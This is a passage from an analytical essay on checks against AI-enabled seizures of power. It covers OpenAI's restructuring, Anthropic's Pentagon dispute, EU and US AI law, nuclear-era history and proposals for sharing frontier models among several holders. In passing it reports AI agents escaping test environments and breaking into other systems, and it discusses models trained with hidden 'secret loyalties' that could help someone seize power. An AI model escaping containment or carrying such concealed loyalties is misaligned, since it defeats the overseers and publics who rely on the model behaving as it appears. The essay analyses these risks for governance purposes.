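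In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it operates, could block the plan because they are responsible for making sure that charities use their assets for their stated purpose. Both are elected by voters, so neither the company nor the president could dismiss them. After talks with their offices and public objections from former employees and others, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

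The final arrangement, in October 2025, was a compromise. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider its mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Investors no longer face a cap on their returns. The attorneys general obtained conditions, including one that allows a safety committee of the nonprofit to stop the release of a model. But almost the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the nonprofit's independence was partly nominal.

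This check survived in a weaker form, and the attorneys general deserve much of the credit. They had legal authority that OpenAI couldn't cancel, and OpenAI wanted their agreement soon because SoftBank had made part of a very large investment conditional on the company restructuring by the end of 2025. A developer that didn't need outside money would have had less reason to negotiate.

### Contract limits on the American military

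Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a supplier can bind a government. The department had used special versions of Claude since March 2025, under contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms and couldn't directly see how the department used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

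The Defense Department didn't object to Anthropic's restrictions at first. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run such weapons on its own, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

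On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Judge Rita Lin later noted that the two threats were contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

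Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

The courts have reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded the statute. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to support. But Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that the designation rested on two statutes and that the second case was before a different court. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes a senior official insisting after Lin's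 ruling that the label still applied.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remains in effect. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had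 favoured the executive.

In April the appeals court had already declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. Courts often defer to the executive in wartime, so a leader who wanted to use AI to seize power would have a strong reason to claim an emergency.

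Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't restore the limits, because Lin's order leaves the department free to choose any AI supplier. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. The two restrictions therefore bound the government only as long as it wanted Claude in particular. The government evidently still wanted Claude to some extent, because it kept negotiating after the designation and later discussed using Mythos in several sensitive areas.

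The two strategies can conflict. Having several frontier developers makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also lets a government look for the supplier with the fewest conditions. A law that imposed the same limits on every supplier, or on the department itself, would avoid the problem. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that the only American rules specific to autonomous weapons are in a departmental directive, which the department could rescind at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose models. Forethought also thinks companies are badly placed to supervise governments, partly because many contracts forbid them to keep any data on how the customer uses the model.

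### Laws on frontier developers

The European Union has the strongest legal powers now in force over general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Changing these rules takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and a large majority of governments, so no company or single European government can repeal them.

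The Commission may soon test its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, a company could keep its most powerful model outside the Commission's authority by using it only for research.

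European law also doesn't apply to military or national security uses, so it wouldn't restrain a government that used AI to take over. The Commission's main sanctions are fines and exclusion from the market, which work on companies that want European customers. A developer that could earn more by using its model itself might accept losing those customers.

In the United States, federal law still contains no comparable powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news publication Transformer, describes three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws:

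- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

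Congress had enacted none of them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, so the rules would first apply to models that can handle tasks 32 times as long as today's models can.

The proposals are mainly about developers. A regulator in the Commerce Department would answer to the president, who could retaliate against a company that had refused a demand by blocking its model. Forethought suggests adding rules on the government's own use of AI to the annual bills that fund and authorise the military and intelligence services, since Congress has to pass those anyway. It also favours logging what government AI systems do and letting whistleblowers in secret programmes speak to Congress. Those measures would give legislators a way to find out about misuse, which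 Anthropic did not have under its contract.

### Which checks were hard to remove

The AI cases differ most in who could undo the check:

| Check | Who could remove it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's list of prohibited uses | Google | Removed after nearly seven years |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Removed after 29 months |
| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | The Defense Department | Still in force |
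| Anthropic's limits on military use | The government, by changing supplier | The government turned to other suppliers and penalised Anthropic |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | OpenAI, unless two attorneys general objected | Survived in a weaker form |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | The EU's legislators | In force, with no major test yet |

Only the last two checks were seriously entrenched, so the failure of the first two is weak evidence about what a well-designed law would do. It mostly confirms that a company will drop a voluntary promise when keeping it would mean falling behind.

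One successful case and one untested law are too few to support a general conclusion about entrenched AI rules. The term-limit data cover a much larger sample of rules that were meant to be hard to change, and leaders got around them in 40 of 60 attempts. But those attempts include only leaders who thought it was worth trying, and most presidents left on time.

Rivals helped enforce some of these rules and undermined others. Opposition parties resist a president who overstays because they want the job themselves. Anthropic's competitors, by contrast, stood to gain if it kept its promise to pause, and their progress made the promise harder to keep. When Anthropic limited military use, other suppliers could take the work. A rival has reason to enforce a limit that applies to everyone, but it may benefit from a limit that only one company has accepted. This is a good argument for laws over individual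 promises, and for having several capable developers who could report one another's violations.

Independent officials made the clearest difference at OpenAI, and a judge gave Anthropic partial protection. Courts rarely stopped a president without help from the public. This may be because a president usually has many ways to influence a court, whereas OpenAI had little influence over the attorneys general. If so, a legal check is more likely to restrain a company than to restrain the government whose judges and officials must enforce it.

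### Restraint without a decisive lead

None of these leaders or companies had a decisive advantage in AI. Presidents who wanted to stay in office needed legislators to pass amendments and police to face the crowds. OpenAI needed investors, and Google and Anthropic were competing with companies of similar ability. Even the US government, by far the most powerful of them, relied on outside suppliers for its AI models.

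The same checks would therefore probably do worse against someone whose AI could replace the people they depended on. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient, and several of the leaders and companies described above did so while they still had much to lose.

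## Historical comparisons: monopoly and spread of weapons

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It neither used them to overpower its rivals nor gave them up, and its plan for international control failed. Nine countries eventually built nuclear arsenals. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though researchers disagree about whether the spread of the bomb is part of the reason. The historical evidence for spreading power is stronger within countries, where rulers who needed millions of soldiers often had to give them political rights.

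### An offer to give up the bomb

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised the government that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years. They wanted to share scientific information and set up international inspections. By March 1946 a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had produced the much more detailed Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, because the panel didn't think inspections alone would work (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

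The plan also included diffusion as a fallback in case its entrenched rule failed. The authority would spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no single country would be left with all of them if the agreement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman appointed to present the plan, changed it before he announced it on 14 June 1946. In his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and that punishment might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium and atomic facilities at the start. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) notes that the United States would give up its stockpile only once it was sure that nobody else could build a bomb.

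Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Each side was asking the other to give up its advantage first and trust a promise about what came later, which is the commitment problem again. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, and that Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

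The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

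Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet targets for American bombers. Many American officials didn't want a deal anyway, and by the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union in 1944, before anyone had a working bomb, but he achieved little, and Roosevelt came to wonder whether he was a security risk. An earlier offer might have failed too, but by 1946 the United States had a valuable monopoly to lose and the Soviet Union was already racing to catch up.

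An AI version of the plan would be harder to verify. In 1946 atomic plants were few and had little civilian use, whereas data centres that train AI also serve banks, shops and hospitals. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is missing from a store, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's computing performance in AI clusters at about 75% in May 2025, and China's at 15%. But companies own much of that hardware, so any agreement would have to bind them as well as states. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025.

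### Four years of monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. That lag was far longer than any current lag between leading AI developers, yet it never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The Americans had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948. They didn't know where many important Soviet targets were, and they expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Europe if war broke out.

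The monopoly also gave its holders less bargaining power than they expected. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman expected a great geopolitical advantage, but Stalin reacted with hostility. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, came to support international control for a while after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations.

Several American air force generals favoured a preventive war while the United States still had the lead, and so at times did the mathematician John von Neumann and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. In April 1950, after the monopoly had ended, a National Security Council paper rejected the idea because an atomic attack wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender, many Americans would find it repugnant, and it would damage relations with allies. Officers kept raising the idea under President Eisenhower.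 In 1954 he asked a group of them what they would do with a victory that left a starving, ungoverned wasteland from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

Hardly any of this restraint came from rules adopted in advance. Truman had ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, but according to CrimeReads, officials later still had no policy on when the country might use the bomb or how to order its use. The restraint came from a small arsenal, a public tired of war and the judgment of two presidents. Overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last also helped. One American war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that reliable news of Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for a strike.

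An AI leader might not share these limits. It could copy its best model as many times as its chips allowed, whereas the Americans had to build each bomb. It would also know roughly how close its rivals were, at least from the models they released. Eisenhower's objection might no longer apply, because a government with enough capable AI systems and robots might be able to run a conquered country without destroying it or sending an army of occupation. But an AI leader may have only months to act, and surprise might be difficult if its rivals had nearly equal models.

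### A spy who feared monopoly

Theodore Hall was a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, when he contacted a Soviet agent in 1944. In 1997 he said he had worried about what an American monopoly might lead to if a depression followed the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. Hall passed on information about the plutonium bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he was never charged, according to Nuclear Museum records. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* notes that some other atomic spies also believed parity would prevent a nuclear war.

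Hall's fear had some basis, since senior American officers later proposed the kind of war he wanted to prevent. But he helped arm a dictator, and although the Soviet bomb gave the United States a rival, it did nothing for the people Stalin ruled. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within a year of the first Soviet test, and historians disagree about how much the bomb encouraged him.

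After Hall gave away an idea, Soviet engineers still needed almost five years to build reactors, produce plutonium and test a weapon. The leaked weights of a frontier model would be a finished product that a recipient with enough chips could use at once. They would also lose their value much faster. A stolen model may be well behind the frontier within a year, while a bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city today.

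### Whether more nuclear states are safer

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for letting nuclear weapons spread. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that gradual spread was better than either no spread or rapid spread. In his view, nuclear weapons make war potentially so destructive that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. A weak state can therefore deter a strong one with a few warheads that would survive a first strike. Slow spread, he thought, gives each new owner and its neighbours time to learn caution.

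Waltz's views only partly support the case for a multipolar world. He thought two great powers were safer than several, because with only two, each knows who threatens it and neither can leave the problem to someone else. He welcomed more nuclear states partly because he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to remain far stronger than all of them.

Scott Sagan replied that organisations, not perfectly rational states, look after the weapons. Sagan, in *More Will Be Worse*, lists three conditions for stable deterrence and argues that military organisations tend to undermine each of them:

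- **Nobody attacks while a rival is still building its arsenal.** American officers kept recommending preventive war after civilian leaders had rejected it. In countries where the army runs the government, no civilian may be able to overrule them.
- **Each side's weapons can survive a first strike.** In the 1950s the US Air Force planned to send its bombers to overseas bases that a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed. It had crowded the facilities together to save money on pipelines and roads, and it resisted change when civilian analysts pointed out the danger. Navy leaders were similarly reluctant to develop missile submarines, which became the safest part of the arsenal.
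- **No weapon goes off by accident or without authority.** In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm.

Sagan's own examples also include two cases in which one superpower helped deter the other from attacking China, which was too weak to protect itself. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and asked Moscow to help or at least stand aside. Moscow refused, and fear of Soviet retaliation was a key reason the Americans dropped the plan. In 1969, the Soviet Union prepared a similar attack, but its leaders held back partly because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert.

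Sagan recognised in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* that India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, offered a new test of the debate. They fought a limited war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 and exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days in May 2025. Waltz's supporters can point out that neither conflict became a full-scale war, while Sagan's can point out that the two countries fought despite having nuclear weapons.

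Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz unfair, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is also weaker evidence of low risk than it looks. If the chance of a nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year, there would still have been a 46% chance of avoiding one for the 77 years to 2026. Assuming a constant yearly risk, the record is strong evidence only against risks above about 4% a year.

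Waltz's argument transfers badly to AI because falling behind may matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. Waltz himself observes that the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, whereas better missiles on one side don't make the other side's missiles useless. A country that can reliably retaliate can therefore safely fall behind. AI models used for hacking or for defending a network are more like battleships, because they may have to compete directly with better models. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. AI is also unlikely to spread as slowly as Waltz thought essential, since the best models improve within months.

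### Counting wars

Researchers have tried to settle the matter statistically by comparing pairs of states. They treat each pair in each year as one observation and test whether conflict is more common when one, both or neither state has nuclear weapons.

The early results favoured diffusion. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was more likely when only one side had nuclear weapons and far less likely when both did. The estimate implied, implausibly, that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. That figure came from a computational error, and Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reworked the analysis and found no significant reduction in the likelihood of war. In an article for LSE (2013), they urged researchers in the field to make their work easy to replicate, because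 policymakers often lack the training to check it.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one side had nuclear weapons. They think this is because states take on wider interests once they have the bomb. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* disputes the finding on low-level conflict, showing that it depends on pooling all pairs of states, including many with no realistic reason to fight, and on treating them as more alike than they are.

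Nuclear rivals may also fight in ways that older data missed. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the usual datasets and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in them. If AI rivals behaved the same way, a balance between them could prevent open war but still lead to a good deal of sabotage and proxy fighting.

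All these studies contain far less information than their hundreds of thousands of observations suggest. Nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, and Kargil is the only conflict between two of them that researchers commonly count as a war, so one more war could change the conclusion. Countries also seek the bomb because they already have dangerous enemies, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of the weapon from that of the rivalry.

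The period before a country gets nuclear weapons may be the most dangerous. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom*, studied conflicts from 1945 to 2001 and concluded that having the weapons brings benefits, but that countries often face violence while acquiring them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 both Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities. Rivals are most tempted to attack a nuclear programme before it produces a weapon, and that period eventually ends. AI development has no comparable endpoint, so a rival could always be about to gain some dangerous new capability.

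### A treaty that limited the spread

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 to prevent that. It let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other signatories promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear work, in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes as much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946.

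Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only four more acquired lasting arsenals: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which signed, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa took apart the six bombs it had built and joined in 1991. This is probably the best record of any attempt to limit a powerful weapon, although the treaty isn't the only reason for it. Waltz noted in 1981 that many more countries could build the bomb than did, often because they felt safe from their neighbours or because an ally protected them. South Korean officials, for example, thought they would lose more in American support than a bomb was worth.

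The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was much better at binding countries without nuclear weapons than those with them. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals more than half a century later, and Italian diplomats complained at the time that the treaty was unequal. Any member can also leave with three months' notice. The treaty had powerful enforcers because it suited the countries that already had the bomb. A similar treaty for AI might keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would leave a few governments or companies in control of the most advanced models and do little to limit how they treated their own citizens.

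An AI treaty would also have to separate permitted uses from dangerous ones without the physical test that nuclear inspectors have. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can allow one and look for the other. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a hospital or a thief without any change to its weights. Negotiations could also take too long. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, ten years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready to sign. Even an AI treaty negotiated in one year could be out of date when it came into force.

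### Soldiers and political rights

The nuclear cases concern power between states, but George Orwell argued that weapons also affect power within them. In his essay *You and the Atomic Bomb*, published in October 1945, he wrote that expensive, complicated weapons such as tanks and bombers favour despotism, while cheap, simple ones such as muskets and rifles give ordinary people a chance. He feared that the atomic bomb would let two or three giant states dominate the world, each unable to conquer the others and safe from revolt at home.

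Later research puts more weight on how many people an army needs. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made much larger armies possible in the nineteenth century because governments could use trains to move and supply troops. In the late twentieth century, accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

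That paper measures army size, so the link to political rights needs other evidence. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth (2016), in *Forged Through Fire*, trace that link from ancient Athens to the twentieth century. They argue that elites shared power when they needed the poor to fight, and became less willing to share it when they didn't. In Athens, poor citizens rowed the warships and could vote in the assembly. In the United States, the need for soldiers helped minorities gain greater civil rights. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth worry that drones are now weakening this bargain.

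There are good reasons to doubt that armies explain most of the spread of democracy:

- Mass armies have served dictators too. Hitler and Stalin conscripted millions without giving them any say in government, and Prussia combined conscription with a voting system that favoured the rich until 1918.
- Factories, trade unions and mass literacy grew in the same period as mass armies, and they also made ordinary people harder to ignore. The threat of revolution, which Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise, doesn't depend on foreign war.
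- Rights have outlasted the need for soldiers. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and Americans kept the vote.

Ferejohn and Rosenbluth partly accept the first objection. Gunpowder already favoured large armies of foot soldiers, but kings and landowners kept control for centuries afterwards. Being needed gives people bargaining power, but they have to be organised enough to use it.

The third objection is encouraging for entrenchment, because it suggests that rules can outlast the balance of power that produced them. But governments that no longer needed conscripts still needed workers, taxpayers, officials and police. AI that could do all those jobs would remove several of these needs at once, which no earlier military technology has done.

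Orwell was half right about the bomb. Two superpowers did dominate the next four decades without conquering each other, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 despite having tens of thousands of warheads. Nuclear weapons are almost useless against a crowd in the ruler's own capital. AI could be much more useful for this purpose, since it can watch people, identify organisers and direct armed robots.

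Cheap weapons have a mixed record as well. Rifles have armed warlords as often as democrats, and Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no effective defense against it. By his rule, AI is both an expensive weapon and a cheap one, because a frontier model is extremely expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. Releasing a model's weights would give many people something like a cheap weapon. Whether that protected them from a government would depend on how much better the government's models were and how many more chips it had to run them.

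## Arrangements between full release and a single holder

Governments have options between letting everyone download a powerful model and leaving it with one company. They can give several institutions access so that each can watch the others, buy military AI from rival suppliers, or develop AI jointly with other countries. They can also try to prevent a large capability gap by slowing the leader or threatening to sabotage it. All of these make it harder for one person to seize power, but they only work if somebody can enforce their rules.

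### Different access for different capabilities

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups weighs two risks that depend on who can use a dangerous capability. A small group might use it to seize power, or it might reach terrorists and foreign enemies. The balance between these risks changes as access widens:

- **Nobody has access.** This is safe only if the model's guardrails can't be circumvented. Otherwise, whoever gets around them becomes the only person with the capability.
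- **One actor has access.** The risk of a coup is very high, and Forethought strongly advises against this arrangement.
- **Several trusted bodies have access.** Auditors, government safety institutes and members of both the executive and the legislature can check one another, and there are few enough of them to monitor.
- **Everyone has access.** Nobody gains an exclusive advantage, but nobody can control misuse either.

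Forethought thinks developers can release most capabilities to the public with negligible risk. For the ones that matter most in a coup, its advice depends on the type:

| Capability | Who should have it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | A limited group, never the public | The executive and the legislature both oversee the work |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, others later | Several parties watch the defenders, who might exploit flaws instead of patching them |
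| AI research | Staff on several teams, auditors and safety institutes | Projects that use more computing power need more approvals |
| Strategy and persuasion | Everyone, if possible | Otherwise, trusted outsiders get the same access as the leaders |

The advice on AI research is meant to prevent secret loyalties, in which someone trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. A chief executive whose staff are mostly AI systems could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to later ones. Auditors with much weaker AI might never find it.

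Strategic advice is different because it is dangerous mainly when only one side has it. A president with superhuman help in planning campaigns and finding legal loopholes is much less of a threat if every opposition party has the same help. For hacking, Anthropic's Project Glasswing roughly followed the recommended order.

The main difficulty with this scheme is that one model usually has several of these capabilities. A developer that wants to share strategic advice with everyone and hacking skills with a few has to give users different permissions on the same model. It can enforce those permissions only by hosting the model, so it keeps the power to cut users off. Forethought also recognises that sharing a model may not be enough if a few people control the computing power needed to get the best results from it.

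### How many holders are enough

A simple calculation, constructed here for illustration and not taken from Forethought, shows why the best number of holders may be small. Suppose *k* institutions each have the same powerful model. A power grab succeeds only if all of them fail to stop it, whether they join in, don't notice or react too slowly. Each fails with probability *q*. A leak needs only one careless or corrupt holder, and each holder leaks the model with probability *r*. If the holders are independent, the chance of a successful power grab is *q*^*k* and, as in the earlier misuse formula, the chance of a leak is

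1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

With *q* at 30% and *r* at 2%, both invented figures, the results are:

| Holders | Power grab | Leak | Sum, if holders are independent | Sum, if half of each holder's failure risk is shared | Sum, if all of it is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 9% | 4% | 13% | 21.6% | 34% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 21.3% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 8.6% | 22.8% | 37.8% |
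| 5 | 0.2% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 24.6% | 39.6% |

If the holders are independent, adding a second removes most of the danger, and the best number is three or four. A fifth raises the risk of a leak by more than it lowers the risk of a power grab.

Adding the two risks together treats a leak and a power grab as equally bad. If a leak were a tenth as bad, the best number of holders would be five. If it were ten times as bad, two holders would be barely better than one, and if it were twenty times as bad, one would be best. This supports Forethought's advice to share strategy widely and weapons research with very few people. But the last case is uncomfortable, because a capability could be so dangerous in the wrong hands that the calculation favours a single holder.

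The benefit of sharing shrinks quickly when the holders can fail together. Suppose there is a 15% chance that something disables every holder at once, while each holder's total risk of failure stays at 30%. The lowest combined risk is then about 21%, and a third holder makes almost no difference. Holders could fail together if one political party controlled the presidency, the legislature and the auditors' appointments, or if every institution relied on AI from the same company to check that company's models. If the holders always fail together, adding more of them only makes a leak more likely.

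The calculation also assumes that one honest institution can stop a power grab alone. If two of the three institutions have to act, the chance that it succeeds rises from 2.7% to 21.6%. A few holders who can intervene may therefore be more useful than many who can only watch.

### What legislators and auditors would need

Forethought recommends giving trusted bodies the same level of access to AI capabilities as the head of state and the developer's executives. Any legislators among them should come from all the major parties. If a developer can't share a capability with these bodies, it should at least share records of who used it and for what. Outside auditors should also check that any redactions in what the developer publishes are appropriate.

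To look for secret loyalties, auditors would need access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. Someone who inserted a secret loyalty may have had to use unusual techniques, which would be much easier to spot in those records than in the model's answers.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with an employee's access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and the company has since let METR and others in. The plan is mainly about model safety, but the same evaluators could notice if a chief executive was running an unmonitored copy of a model.

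An evaluator who sees a violation still needs to report it to someone with the power to act. Forethought suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent bodies if anyone asks for help with a coup. That might save time, but it doesn't help if those bodies have no authority over the company or if the plotters have already retrained the models.

If every member of a large parliament had a copy of the weights, a leak would be close to certain. At the 2% risk per copy used above, even ten separate copies carry an 18% chance of a leak. Using the developer's own service avoids this, but then the developer can cut the legislature off. A single copy on computers that the legislature controls, with a small technical staff, would probably be a better compromise. It would add only one holder, and the developer couldn't withdraw it, but it would soon be out of date unless the legislature had a legal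 right to new versions.

### Rival suppliers for one army

Forethought recommends that armies buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single company can subvert enough of them for a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently has a 5% chance of delivering compromised systems. Buying from four suppliers instead of one raises the chance that at least some of the army's systems are compromised from 5% to 19%, but lowers the chance that all of them are from 5% to less than one in 100,000.

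This protection disappears if all four suppliers use AI from the same project to design or control their weapons. The chance that someone has compromised everything is then 5% again, however many manufacturers there are. Forethought therefore wants the AI to come from several projects too. It considers a shared source quite likely if one project's AI is much better at military research than any other's. That AI might also reuse the same software across many weapons, so a few flaws would let a hacker take over most of the force.

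Having several suppliers may not be enough to prevent a coup. A coup may need only a fraction of an army, so one compromised supplier out of four could be dangerous if the weapons from the other three didn't respond. The arrangement also does nothing about weapons that work as designed. If all four suppliers build robots that obey the president, the president can order all the robots to surround parliament.

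Forethought proposes rules about command to deal with the second problem. Different officers could control separate groups of weapons, or using a large group of weapons could require approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More speculatively, a government could forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on its own citizens. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgment. These rules would make an army slower and more expensive to run, so generals would press for exceptions in a crisis.

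### A joint project of several countries

Several governments could develop frontier AI together, so that none of them controlled it alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what should happen if the first project to build AGI becomes powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. The note presents its recommendations as tentative and doesn't claim they are best once other risks are considered.

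Forethought favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, because private companies' governance was never designed for political power and because the other governments in a coalition could oppose one that became authoritarian. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a project that included every country. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a joint project, the figure was 31%.

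Forethought prefers an unusual voting rule, in which each country's votes roughly reflect its size at the start and then stay fixed. If each country had one vote, around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes followed population, a country might use future technology to increase its population quickly and take control. Forethought admits that fixed votes could become very disproportionate over time.

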